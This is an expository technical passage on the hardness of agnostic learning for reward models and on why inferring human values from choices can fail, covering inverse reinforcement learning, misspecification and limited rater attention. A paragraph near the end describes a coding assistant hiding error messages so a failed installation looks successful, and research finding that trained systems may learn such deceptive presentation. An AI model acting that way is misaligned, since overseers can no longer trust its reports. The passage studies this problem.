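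Statistical query algorithms use the data only through averages of limited precision. Daniely proved, without relying on any unproved assumption, that none of them can efficiently beat chance on every distribution, even if the best rule's error shrinks towards zero as the number of features grows. According to *Weighted Polynomial Approximations* (Bun and Steinke, 2014), these algorithms include essentially every known learning technique except Gaussian elimination.

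*Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) reached a similar conclusion for numerical features from an assumption that cryptographers already rely on. The assumption is that no fast algorithm can approximate the shortest distances in every lattice, which is a regular grid of points in many dimensions. It is weaker than Daniely's assumption in one respect, because it requires only some lattices to be hard, while Daniely's requires randomly chosen instances to be hard.

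In Tiegel's construction, the inputs lie in thin parallel layers, and the labels alternate between A and B from one layer to the next. Someone who knows the direction the layers are stacked in can predict almost every label with a polynomial. If the features include products of the original coordinates, this polynomial is a weighted sum of those features. A fast algorithm that doesn't have the direction can't distinguish the data from a structureless cloud of inputs labeled by coin flips.

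### Bell-shaped inputs

These results allow the inputs to have any distribution. Real features might follow a simpler one, so theorists also study standard Gaussian inputs, in which each feature independently follows a bell curve. Learning is easier with these inputs, but getting arbitrarily close to the best rule still takes a long time.

Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023) proved this in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*. They assumed that even algorithms allowed somewhat more than polynomial time can't solve Learning with Errors, the problem of distinguishing linear equations with a hidden solution and small errors from equations whose right-hand sides are random. Their hard example again uses stripes, but now the stripes fill the whole space. Suppose the stripes are 0.1 standard deviations wide. The best weighted-sum rule puts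 its boundary between two stripes at the centre. On each side of the boundary the A and B stripes almost cancel out, so the rule is wrong on about 48% of inputs. An algorithm that found a rule within one percentage point of this would beat chance, and so reveal that the labels aren't random.

If the permitted excess risk $\varepsilon$ shrinks as the number of features $d$ grows, the running time must be at least about $d^{1/\varepsilon^\alpha}$ for every $\alpha$ below 2, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Tiegel independently proved nearly the same bound from the lattice assumption.

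Failing to find the best weighted-sum rule matters much less in this example than in Dora's case. The labels contain no noise, so the noise floor is zero and the best rule's 48% error rate is all approximation error. Flipping a coin is only 2 percentage points worse. Dora's best rule is wrong on 1% of comparisons, so guessing would be 49 points worse.

The latest result covers the rules closest to a simple reward model, one that scores answers by a weighted sum of features. Its predictions are weighted-sum rules with a threshold of zero, but the proof by Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren needed rules with other thresholds. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) removed this limitation by showing that a zero-threshold rule along the hidden direction already beats chance. Under the same assumption about Learning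 with Errors, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find a zero-threshold rule within $1/(\log d)^{1/2+c}$ of the best one, for any $c > 0$. This describes how the running time grows with $d$, but doesn't give the time needed for a model with, say, 4,096 features.

### Algorithms that work under extra assumptions

The main positive result comes from polynomial regression, an algorithm by Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio. It codes each label $y$ as $+1$ for A and $-1$ for B, then fits a polynomial $p$ of limited degree that minimises the average of $|p(x) - y|$. Linear programming can find this polynomial because the loss is convex. The algorithm then tries different cut-offs and predicts A whenever $p(x)$ is above the best one.

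To see why this works, let $f^*$ be the best weighted-sum rule and $q$ a polynomial close to it. Ignoring estimation error, the fitted polynomial $p$ has at most the loss of $q$, so

$$\mathbb{E}|p(x)-y| \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}|q(x)-y| \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}|q(x)-f^*(x)| + 2L^*.$$

The factor 2 appears because a wrong prediction differs from the label by 2. If the cut-off is a random number between $-1$ and $1$, the chance of misclassifying an input is at most $|p(x)-y|/2$. Some cut-off does at least as well as the average, so its risk is at most

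$$L^* + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}|q(x)-f^*(x)|.$$

The excess risk is therefore small if a polynomial can approximate the best rule well. But the rule jumps from $-1$ to $+1$ at its boundary, and because polynomials are smooth, they need a high degree to approximate a jump. For Gaussian inputs, the required degree is on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 features, a polynomial of degree 4 has 4.6 million coefficients and one of degree 10 has 47 trillion.

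Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer (2026), in *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area*, extended this bound to other classes. If the boundary between the A and B regions has area $\Gamma$, counting area more heavily where inputs are common, a polynomial degree of about $\Gamma^2/\varepsilon^2$ is enough, up to a logarithmic factor. Narrow stripes have a far larger boundary than a weighted-sum rule, so approximating them takes a much higher degree. Pesenti and colleagues describe polynomial regression as practically the only efficient method of agnostic learning under assumptions about the inputs.

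The method depends on those assumptions. Bun and Steinke proved that if a feature has slightly heavier tails than an exponential distribution, with a density proportional to $e^{-|x|^{0.99}}$, polynomials of any degree stay a fixed distance away from the best threshold. So polynomial regression can't get arbitrarily close to the best rule even with a single feature, although trying every cut-off would solve that problem easily. Even a proof that one algorithm fails is therefore not evidence of a computational gap.

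Faster algorithms exist for developers who accept a weaker guarantee or can choose which comparisons to ask for:

| Guaranteed risk | Inputs | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| $L^* + \varepsilon$ | Gaussian | $d^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$ |
| $(1+\mu)L^* + \varepsilon$ | Uniform on a sphere | Polynomial in $d^{\log^3(1/\mu)/\mu^2}$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
| $C L^* + \varepsilon$, for some fixed $C$ | Gaussian | Polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$ |
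| $L^* + \varepsilon$, with chosen questions | Gaussian | Polynomial in $d$, times $2^{\text{poly}(1/\varepsilon)}$ |

The first row is polynomial regression, whose running time is polynomial in $d$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$. But with 10,000 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formula gives $10^{400}$ steps, even ignoring the constant in the $O$.

*A PTAS for Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (Daniely, 2014) achieves the second guarantee. Its algorithm first finds a rough weighted-sum rule. Far from its boundary, this rule almost always agrees with the best one, so the algorithm runs polynomial regression only in a thin strip around the boundary. If the best rule is wrong on 1% of comparisons, the algorithm guarantees an error of about 1.5% with $\mu = 0.5$ and about 1.1% with $\mu = 0.1$. Ignoring constants, the exponent of $d$ in the running time is about 1 for $\mu = 0.5$ and 1,200 for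 $\mu = 0.1$. The function it returns may not be a weighted-sum rule, but *Agnostic Proper Learning of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2021) gives algorithms for both guarantees that always return one.

The third guarantee needs far fewer comparisons. The learner in *Privacy for Free in Efficient Agnostic Halfspace Learning* (Racca, Sanyal and Singhal, 2026) achieves it with on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons, which is 1 million for 10,000 features and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. It also protects privacy, because replacing a single comparison barely changes the probabilities of its possible outputs. For Gaussian inputs, a fast learner can therefore do well whenever some weighted-sum rule fits very well, but removing the last constant factor is slow.

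Letting the learner choose its questions helps in a different way. In *Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023), the learner can ask for the label of any input. By asking about neighbouring inputs, it can estimate the few directions in which the labels change, and it then fits a polynomial in those directions alone. The running time no longer includes the number of features raised to a power that depends on $1/\varepsilon$. For example, with 10,000 features and an exponent of 16, that factor falls from $10{,}000^{16}$ to $2^{16}$, which is 65,536.

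A developer would struggle to use this method on chatbot answers because it requires pairs of answers with whatever feature values the learner chooses, and many combinations of values may not correspond to any text a person could judge. If the inputs can have any distribution, the problem remains hard even when the learner chooses the questions.

### Random mistakes are easier

Fast algorithms can also cope with random mistakes. If each of Dora's labels is reversed with the same probability $e$, independently of everything else, the average product of a feature and the label is multiplied by $1-2e$. With $e = 0.01$, every such average shrinks by 2%, so their relative sizes still identify the same rule. An adversary can instead put all the exceptions where they mislead the learner most. Bhattacharyya and colleagues credit Blum, Frieze, Kannan and Vempala with the first efficient algorithm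 for random mistakes, which works for any distribution of inputs.

People probably slip more often on difficult comparisons than on easy ones. Theorists call this Massart noise if the chance of a reversed label varies with the input but never exceeds some limit below one half. Fast algorithms can bring the error down to about that limit. But if Dora slips 10% of the time on a few difficult comparisons and almost never on the rest, the best rule has an error far below 10%. *Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2022) gave the first proof that learning under such noise is computationally hard when the inputs can have any distribution. So even if human mistakes are just noise, the problem isn't easy unless they are about equally likely on every comparison.

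### What developers minimise instead

Developers rarely search for the rule with the fewest mistakes. When the features are fixed and the score is a weighted sum of them, they minimise the logistic loss instead. This loss is convex, so a computer can quickly find weights close to the best ones, and the model has no computational gap when its fit is measured by the logistic loss.

The difficulty returns when the model is judged by its share of wrong predictions. Huang and Juba cite a proof that even with Gaussian inputs, minimising a convex loss can give an error that exceeds the best rule's error, $L^*$, by a factor on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/L^*)}$. The square root is about 2.1 when $L^*$ is 1% and 3.7 when it is one in a million. With arbitrary inputs the result can be far worse, since under Daniely's assumption no fast method is guaranteed to beat chance.

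If the developer also trains the features, as in a deep network, the logistic loss is generally no longer convex in the weights. The optimiser may then fail to find the best fit even under the logistic loss.

### Whether human preferences are a hard case

These theorems leave open whether a feasible system can learn human values. Efficient agnostic learning requires success on every distribution, so a hardness theorem only has to show that fast learners fail on some distributions. Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz point out that their method takes a particular learning algorithm and constructs a distribution on which that algorithm fails. Cryptographic constructions are stronger, because a randomly chosen hidden direction makes all fast algorithms fail at once. In both cases, theorists design the labels to look random, and nobody has shown that human preferences resemble them.

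There is some evidence that human preferences, taken as a whole, are not this hard to learn. In the hardest constructions no fast learner beats chance, but the reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* was right on 72.8% of its test comparisons. Part of a person's preferences could still be hard to learn. If a simple rule predicts 90% of comparisons and the other 10% follow something like the hidden layers, a fast learner would get half of that 10% wrong. The computational gap would then be about 5 percentage points, even though the model seemed to work well.

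People can answer quickly even when their preferences are hard to infer from examples. Someone who knows the hidden direction can label any input at once, but a learner who sees only the labels can't find the direction.

### Neural networks and the comparison class

The NP-hardness results do not apply to neural networks, but those of Daniely and Tiegel do, because they cover every function that a computer can evaluate quickly. Under their assumptions, no polynomial-time method of training a network can match the best weighted-sum rule on every distribution.

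A network doesn't need to match the best weighted-sum rule to predict human preferences well, so this difficulty matters less for human values than it may seem. Real preferences may follow patterns that a network learns easily but no weighted sum can express. The network could then have a much lower risk than the best weighted-sum rule, even though it isn't guaranteed to match that rule in general.

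A developer might hope to escape the problem by choosing a richer comparison class, but the hardness carries over. Suppose a class $H'$ contains every function in $H$. Then its best function is at least as good, and an efficient agnostic learner for $H'$ would satisfy

$$L(\hat h) \leq L^*(H') + \varepsilon \leq L^*(H) + \varepsilon.$$

An efficient agnostic learner for a class that contains $H$ would also be an efficient agnostic learner for $H$. So if weighted-sum rules have no efficient agnostic learner, neither does a class of networks that can represent them. A richer class lowers the approximation error, but fast algorithms may not be able to achieve all of that improvement.

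Richer classes can also be hard to learn even when a rule in the class fits perfectly. Suppose Dora prefers A exactly when it passes two tests, each based on a weighted sum of features, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Tiegel (2026), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, notes that nobody knows whether a polynomial-time algorithm can learn even this combination of two rules. Linear programming solves the realizable problem for a single weighted-sum rule, but it doesn't solve realizable problems in general.

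### Why good results don't show that the fit is best

Practical success doesn't prove that the computational gap is small. Suppose a trained model is wrong on 27% of fresh comparisons and further training doesn't help. The best function in its class might be wrong on 26% or on 1%, because the model's measured error gives only an upper bound on $L^*$, up to sampling error.

The hardness proofs also show why a developer can't easily check whether a much better function exists. They rest on the difficulty of distinguishing a dataset that some rule fits almost perfectly from one with random labels. If the assumptions are right, no fast test will always give the correct answer. A large network may fit every training label on such data and still do no better than chance on new comparisons. The failure would then look like estimation error, although no feasible amount of extra data would help a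 fast learner.

Repeating the questions doesn't settle this either. In the stripes example, consistent answers would show that the error isn't noise, but they wouldn't show whether the model class lacks a good function or the training algorithm failed to find one.

An auditor looking for groups that a model serves badly has a similar problem when the groups are defined by weighted sums of people's characteristics. Huang and Juba proved, under the assumption about Learning with Errors, that no fast algorithm is guaranteed to find a group whose disparity is even a small fraction of the largest one, even if that fraction shrinks polynomially as the number of characteristics grows. The result holds even for Gaussian inputs. So a badly served group may still exist even if an auditor's search finds none.

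A developer can test the training algorithm by keeping the real inputs and replacing the human labels with those of a known function in the class. The developer then reverses 1% of the labels, concentrating the changes on one kind of comparison because random mistakes are easier to handle. The known function is wrong on only 1% of these labels, so if the trained model is wrong on 20% of fresh comparisons labelled the same way, at least 19 points of its error come from lack of data or from the training algorithm. If adding data doesn't reduce the error, the algorithm is the likelier cause, though a different fast algorithm might still succeed. If the model reaches 1%, the algorithm has passed the test only for that function, and people's actual preferences may be harder to find.

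## When a good prediction of choices gives the wrong values

A developer may be wrong about what a person wants even when a model predicts that person's choices as well as any function could, with no approximation error, estimation error or computational gap.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example in which Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. Both explanations predict the same choice. But an assistant should cook vegetables more often if Alice enjoys them, and look for a healthier ice cream if she eats them for her health.

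We can't use agnostic guarantees to tell these explanations apart. The risk of a function, the best-in-class risk $L^*$ and the noise floor all depend only on the distribution $D$ of comparisons and answers. If two different sets of values produce the same $D$, every theorem about $D$ gives the same result for both.

Inferring the wrong values does no harm if the developer only wants to predict or imitate a person's choices. It matters if the system has to act in situations the person has never faced, or make better decisions than the person would.

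### Accurate predictions from the wrong explanation

Inverse reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for inferring what people want from what they do. It represents their wants as a reward function, which assigns a number to each situation or action, and their behaviour as a policy. To infer the reward function from the policy, the developer needs a behavioural model, which specifies how people act on their wants.

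Steinhardt and Evans, in a post on the AI Alignment Forum, describe someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which this person enjoys boring tasks is right on 99% of the days. A model that includes the goal could be right every day. But if it is slightly wrong about how the work leads to the goal and gets two days wrong, its accuracy is 98%, and a learner that minimises mistakes will choose the model with the wrong values. Even if the class contains a model that is right every day, an agnostic learner with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ may return the one in which the person enjoys boring tasks.

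Steinhardt and Evans also simulated a person who has nine days to do a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. They set the disutility of the work at 1 and used two learners to infer how much the person valued finishing. The first learner modeled people as rational apart from random noise. After six days of waiting, it gave a very high probability that finishing was worth less than 1, because a rational person who cared would have started on day 1. The second learner allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to the present, and never gave a high probability that the person didn't care.

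One objection is that real behaviour contains more detail than these examples. Someone who studies for an exam studies differently from someone who reads for fun, so the correct explanation should predict the details better. Steinhardt and Evans call this reasonable but point out that models of the underlying mechanism have sometimes predicted worse than cruder ones. For years, language models that treated text as a chain of words predicted it better than models built on grammatical structure. Neural networks have since replaced both kinds of model, but the example still shows that a more faithful explanation doesn't always predict better.

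They suggest focusing on the predictions most closely tied to the person's goals, such as what happens on day 100. The developer then needs some idea of the goals in advance to identify those predictions.

### Why simplicity does not settle the question

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behavior isn't enough to identify their values. Scientists usually choose this way when several explanations fit equally well. The paper models a person as a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which contains all the person's biases and turns any reward function into a policy. An explanation $(p, R)$ fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

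At least three absurd or trivial explanations always fit:

| Explanation | What Alice wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Nothing | She takes the same actions whatever she wants |
| Perfectly rational | Exactly what she does | She picks the action with the highest reward |
| Perfectly irrational | The opposite of what she does | She picks the action with the lowest reward |

These explanations are also among the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any program for an explanation that fits can compute Alice's policy by applying the planner to the reward function. A few more lines turn that policy into any of the three explanations in the table. So each of the three needs at most a few more lines than the simplest explanation that fits.

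The same argument applies to a sensible explanation of Alice, in which she values her health and is sometimes weak-willed. If we reverse the sign of the reward function and have the planner reverse it back, we get an explanation in which she wants the exact opposite. This explanation fits her choices equally well and is almost as simple, so simplicity can't rule it out.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without a proof, that sensible explanations are much more complex than the three in the table. A sensible explanation has to specify how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Which explanations count as sensible also depends on who is judging, since people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, a learner that prefers simple explanations would choose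 a wrong one.

More data would not help, because the argument already assumes that the learner knows the person's whole policy. If nothing is known about the planner, then for any policy the learner adopts, some reward function fits the person's behaviour but gives the learner at least half the largest possible regret. Regret is the value lost compared with acting optimally.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the correct explanation is the shortest program, so Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which the few extra lines are short. But designing a language to favour the correct explanation would require already knowing that explanation.

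The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a related point in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" version of the problem, the developer has unlimited computing power and unlimited data about human behaviour. The developer could then predict people perfectly, but a system that copied them would also copy their mistakes. To do better than people, the system needs a model of which actions are mistakes, and Christiano considers this the hard part.

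People work out what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to people too, so people must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a developer who builds in a few of them could infer the rest from data.

Reward models already include an assumption about how people's choices relate to their values. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people choose the answer they value more at least half the time, which rules out the explanation that they are perfectly irrational and always choose the answer they value less. It is harder to say how accurate such an assumption has to be.

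### Three models of behaviour and the errors they tolerate

Most work in inverse reinforcement learning uses one of three behavioural models. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the total discounted reward a person can expect from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount rate $\gamma$, so with $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward one step later counts 90% as much.

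An optimal person only takes actions with the highest $Q$. A Boltzmann-rational person takes better actions more often, according to

$$\Pr[a \mid s] \propto e^{\beta Q(s,a)},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. For a single choice between two answers with $\beta = 1$, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. A person who follows the maximum causal entropy model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(R_t + \alpha H_t\big)\Big],$$

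where $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $H_t$ is the entropy of the choice, a measure of how random it is. Such a person gives up some reward to keep behaviour varied, and plans for that variety in later steps too.

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out how far a real person may depart from each model before a learner with unlimited data infers a wrong reward function. They counted an inferred reward function as right if it had the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, if it ranked all policies in the same order.

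| Assumed model | Best policies are still correct if | Ranking of all policies is still correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | The model is exactly right | Never guaranteed, even if the model is right |
| Boltzmann-rational | The person takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often | Only the value of $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | The behaviour is what the model predicts for some reward function with the same best policies | Only the value of $\alpha$ is wrong |

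The Boltzmann model is the most robust. Suppose someone picks the best action 60% of the time and otherwise chooses at random. A learner that assumes the Boltzmann model will still find the best action, though it may misjudge how much worse the others are. But someone who puts off a valuable task on eight days out of nine takes the wrong action most of the time, so that guarantee doesn't apply.

### How a small error in the model becomes a large one in the reward

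None of these models is robust to a wrong discount rate. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows why with a small example that has a direct route and a detour. To add numbers to that example, suppose the direct route gives a person a reward of 1 and the two steps of the detour give nothing. The person's discount rate is 0.90, but the developer assumes 0.88.

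| Rewards on the detour | Direct route | Detour at the assumed 0.88 | Detour at the true 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 (true) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| −88, then +100 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

At the assumed rate, both sets of rewards make the direct route better by 1, so they explain the person's behaviour equally well. But at the true rate, the wrong set makes the detour better, so a learner that chose this set would fit every choice perfectly and still get the person's preference backwards.

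A smaller error in the discount rate can cause the same problem. If the developer assumes a rate of 0.899, rewards of −1,798 and +2,000 have the same effect. Discount rates are also hard to measure, and Skalse and Abate note that published estimates for people vary fairly widely.

The same happens if the developer is wrong about the effects of actions. Suppose a floor is so slippery that a step to the right goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each a third of the time. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right. A second gives −1 for a straight move and 2 for a diagonal one, which also averages 1. If moves to the left have the same rewards with the signs reversed, the two functions lead to identical behaviour on this floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first function rewards moving right and the second rewards moving left.

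To measure such errors, Skalse and Abate remove all differences between two reward functions that don't affect how they rank policies, scale both functions to length 1 and take half the distance between them. The result is 0 if the functions rank all policies the same way and 1 if they rank them in opposite ways. They proved that if the assumed discount rate is wrong by any amount, or the assumed effects of actions are wrong, an error below 0.5 can't be guaranteed for any of the three models. They describe functions 0.5 apart as nearly unrelated. By their formula, unrelated functions are about 0.71 apart, so an error of 0.5 is large but somewhat less bad than they suggest.

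Another theorem shows that a small error in the observed behaviour can reverse the inferred preference. The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that people choose A 50.25% of the time if A's score is 0.01 higher than B's, and 49.75% of the time if it is 0.01 lower, so an error of half a percentage point in the measured rate is enough. The reversal may matter little to someone whose preference is this weak, but the theorem also holds for large rewards, because most of their size may cancel out, as −88 and +100 do.

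These are all worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. A learner that prefers small rewards would choose rewards of 0 and 0 over −88 and +100. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward functions may help, as long as the true one is not excluded. Their longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites experiments by Chan and colleagues with many behavioural models from psychology. Wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee, but they don't show that the method usually fails.

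The discount rate and the effects of actions also don't matter when people compare two finished answers to a single question, though they do for systems that act over many steps.

### Means treated as ends

Marklund and colleagues constructed a small environment in which a perfect fit to people's choices leads to the worst possible behaviour. It has three states. In each state except the last, the system can try to move on or stay. With their two free parameters set to 10% and 20, the environment works as follows:

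| State | True reward per step | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Trying to move on succeeds 10% of the time | 0 |
| Means | −1 | The system can move on or stay | 15.8 |
| End | 20 | The system returns to the common state | 18.4 |

The best policy is always to move on. The system then spends 10 of every 12 steps in the common state and one in each of the others, which gives an average reward of $(20-1)/12 \approx 1.6$ per step. The value of a state is how much more total reward the system can expect from there than from the common state under this policy. The means state has a high value despite its negative reward because it leads to the end state.

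People compare pairs of short clips. Each clip shows one step, and both clips in a pair start from the same state. Marklund and colleagues assume that people judge a clip by the rewards collected so far plus the value of the state where it ends. The shared starting state cancels out, so people choose a clip that ends in $s$ over one that ends in $s'$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(V(s) - V(s')\big).$$

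The developer assumes that people judge a clip only by the rewards in it, and fits $\sigma\big(\hat r(s) - \hat r(s')\big)$. The best fit is $\hat r = V$, up to a constant. This predicts the choice probabilities exactly, so the approximation error is zero, but the learned reward for each state is the state's value rather than its reward.

Under this learned reward, moving on earns an average of $(15.8 + 18.4)/12 \approx 2.9$ per step, while staying in the means state earns 15.8. A system that maximises the learned reward therefore stays there forever and receives a true reward of −1 per step, the lowest average any policy can get. Marklund and colleagues proved that this happens for any chance of success strictly between 0 and 1, if the reward for reaching the end is large enough. With a 10% chance of success, any reward above 1.12 is enough.

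People chose reaching the end over staying in the means state 93% of the time. A system that did whatever people preferred at each step would have behaved optimally. The failure comes from adding up numbers that already include future value.

Even partly confusing reward with value can leave the system stuck. Marklund and colleagues prove that if the learned reward is 90% true reward and 10% value, the system still gets stuck when the end is worth more than 900 and the chance of leaving the common state is below 3.3%. In general, they expect trouble when the most rewarding states are hard to revisit and some useful but unrewarding state is easy to stay in.

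Something similar has happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Ibarz and colleagues trained a system on a reward function learned from people, and the system stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists first ask a patient to resist a compulsion for a minute and then for longer. A system that learned to value the one-minute exercises might repeat them forever, because a cured patient would stop coming.

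The theorem covers only the three-state environment, and Marklund and colleagues doubt that real learned rewards are an exact mixture of reward and value. The problem is more likely in long conversations and in systems that carry out tasks than in a chatbot that gives one answer per question, because such a chatbot has no state to stay in.

### People who don't look closely or can't see everything

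People may also compare answers without noticing what matters. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models this by giving each comparison its own level of attention $a$ and bias $b$:

$$\log\frac{\Pr[\text{A chosen}]}{\Pr[\text{B chosen}]} = b + a\,\Delta.$$

Here $\Delta$ is how much better A is by the person's own standards, after careful thought. The bias covers habits such as favouring the more fluent answer.

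Suppose 60% of people choose A, which makes the left side 0.41. People may have looked carefully and found A slightly better ($a=1$, $\Delta=0.41$). A may be far better, but in a way that is hard to notice ($a=0.1$, $\Delta=4.1$). Or B may be better but A more fluent ($a=1$, $\Delta=-2$, $b=2.41$). Xing proved that any set of values is consistent with any choice probabilities under some combination of attention and bias. A Bradley–Terry fit always assigns a small difference in value to a near-even split. This is most worrying for answers that are subtly misleading or unsafe, because the difference may be large but hard to see.

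Differences in attention can even reverse the learned ranking. In Xing's example, everyone values A at 2, B at 1 and C at 0, and there is no bias. With attention levels at which the effect is easy to see, people choose as follows:

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Choose the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% |

Suppose answer A is better than B, B is better than C, and most people choose the better answer in every pair. If the pairs come up equally often, A can still win only 60% of its comparisons while B wins 64%, because people easily notice that B is better than C. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these choices ranks answers by their win rates, so it puts B first even with unlimited data.

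Low attention also makes each comparison less informative. Suppose a developer knows that one of two answers is better by 1 and wants to identify it correctly 95% of the time. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least 4 comparisons at an attention level of 1 and at least 325 at 0.1.

Xing looked for signs of uneven attention in 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of anonymous language models. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds between models, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations without real cycles. Chance alone would rarely produce a share this large ($p = 0.008$). But pooling different people and prompts can also produce cycles, so the result doesn't show that uneven attention was the cause. After correcting for sampling noise, using one score per model worsened predictions by only about 0.0013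 bits per vote. This small misfit is little evidence about the error in values, which can be large even when the fit is perfect.

Even people who pay full attention sometimes see only part of what a system did. Suppose a coding assistant installs a program and people judge the installation by its log. If the assistant hides the error messages, a failed installation looks like a successful one. A reward model that scores clean logs highly will predict people's choices well, even though people want a working program. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang et al., 2024) shows that a system trained on such judgments may learn to make its results look better than they are, or to waste effort on making good work visible.

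### Evidence that would separate the explanations

More comparisons of the same kind can't separate explanations that predict the same answers. Different kinds of evidence can, but each relies on an assumption about people:

| What is unclear | Useful evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people value a state in itself or for what it leads to | Comparisons of long clips in which the system stays there | People count both past rewards and future prospects |
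| Whether two answers are equally good or hard to tell apart | Judgments by people with more time or help | The extra time or help changes attention but not values or biases |
| Whether people like an answer or only its position on the screen | The same pair shown in both orders | The order affects both answers equally |
| Whether someone is impatient or doesn't care | Choices between known rewards now and later | The person discounts the task in the same way |
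| Whether a result was good or only looked good | Judgments based on the full record | People understand the record |

In the three-state environment, long clips would reveal the error. Suppose people compare a clip of 20 steps in the means state with a clip of 20 steps in the common state. Under Marklund and colleagues' assumption, they judge the first to be worth $-20 + 15.8 = -4.2$ and the second to be worth 0, so they choose the second 98% of the time. The reward function learned from short clips predicts that they will almost certainly choose the first. The developer would also have to change the formula, because fitting the old one to longer clips produces a mixture of reward and value.

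To deal with inattentive raters, Xing suggests recording response times. In data from a perceptual task, Xing found that response times and eye movements carry information that the choices alone do not. A developer could also give a random half of the raters more time. If raters split 50–50 between two answers, but those with more time split 80–20, the answers probably weren't equally good.

Watching people in several environments helps if the behavioural model is right. In the slippery-floor example, seeing the person on a dry floor would show which direction they want to go. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this may not work when the person's rationality is also unknown, since a different planner can explain the new behaviour too.

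The developer can also ask people which of their choices they regard as mistakes. The answers are useful evidence, though even the order of the questions can change them. But answering a question is also behaviour, so someone who always said the opposite of what they meant would give the same answers as an honest person with opposite values. To rule out the first possibility, the developer has to assume that people usually mean what they say.

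## What a small misfit costs once a system optimises it

A system that acts on a reward model looks for the options with the highest scores, and some of those scores may be high only because the model is wrong. The resulting loss of true value, compared with acting optimally, is called regret. Even if people's choices reveal what they want, a small average error in the model can lead to large regret.

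### From risk to regret

Suppose a chatbot writes two answers, the developer shows the user the one the model scores higher, and true rewards lie between 0 and 1. The user loses reward only if the model ranks the pair wrongly, and then at most 1, so the expected loss is at most the share of pairs that the model misranks. With $n$ answers, the top-scoring answer is worse than the best one only if the model misranks those two. There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so if the model misranks a share $L$ of random pairs, the expected loss is at most $L\,n(n-1)/2$. For $L = 0.01$, this bound is 0.06 with 4 answers and 1.2 with 16, which is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway.

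The share of wrong rankings ignores how much is at stake in each pair. We get a more useful bound from the difference between the learned reward $\hat r$ and the true reward $r^*$. (Comparisons don't determine the level of a reward, so we first shift $\hat r$ by whatever constant makes it fit best.) Suppose this difference is at most $\varepsilon$ for every option. Let $y^*$ be the best option and $\hat y$ the one with the highest score. Then

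$$r^*(y^*) - r^*(\hat y) = \underbrace{[r^*(y^*) - \hat r(y^*)]}_{\leq\, \varepsilon} + \underbrace{[\hat r(y^*) - \hat r(\hat y)]}_{\leq\, 0} + \underbrace{[\hat r(\hat y) - r^*(\hat y)]}_{\leq\, \varepsilon} \leq 2\varepsilon.$$

If no score is off by more than 0.01, the system loses at most 0.02, however many options it considers.

Learning guarantees usually limit only the average error over the training data. Let $\mu(y)$ be how often option $y$ occurs in the data, $\pi(y)$ how often the optimised system chooses it, and $C$ the largest value of $\pi(y)/\mu(y)$. If the average error on the data is $\varepsilon$, the average error on the system's own choices is

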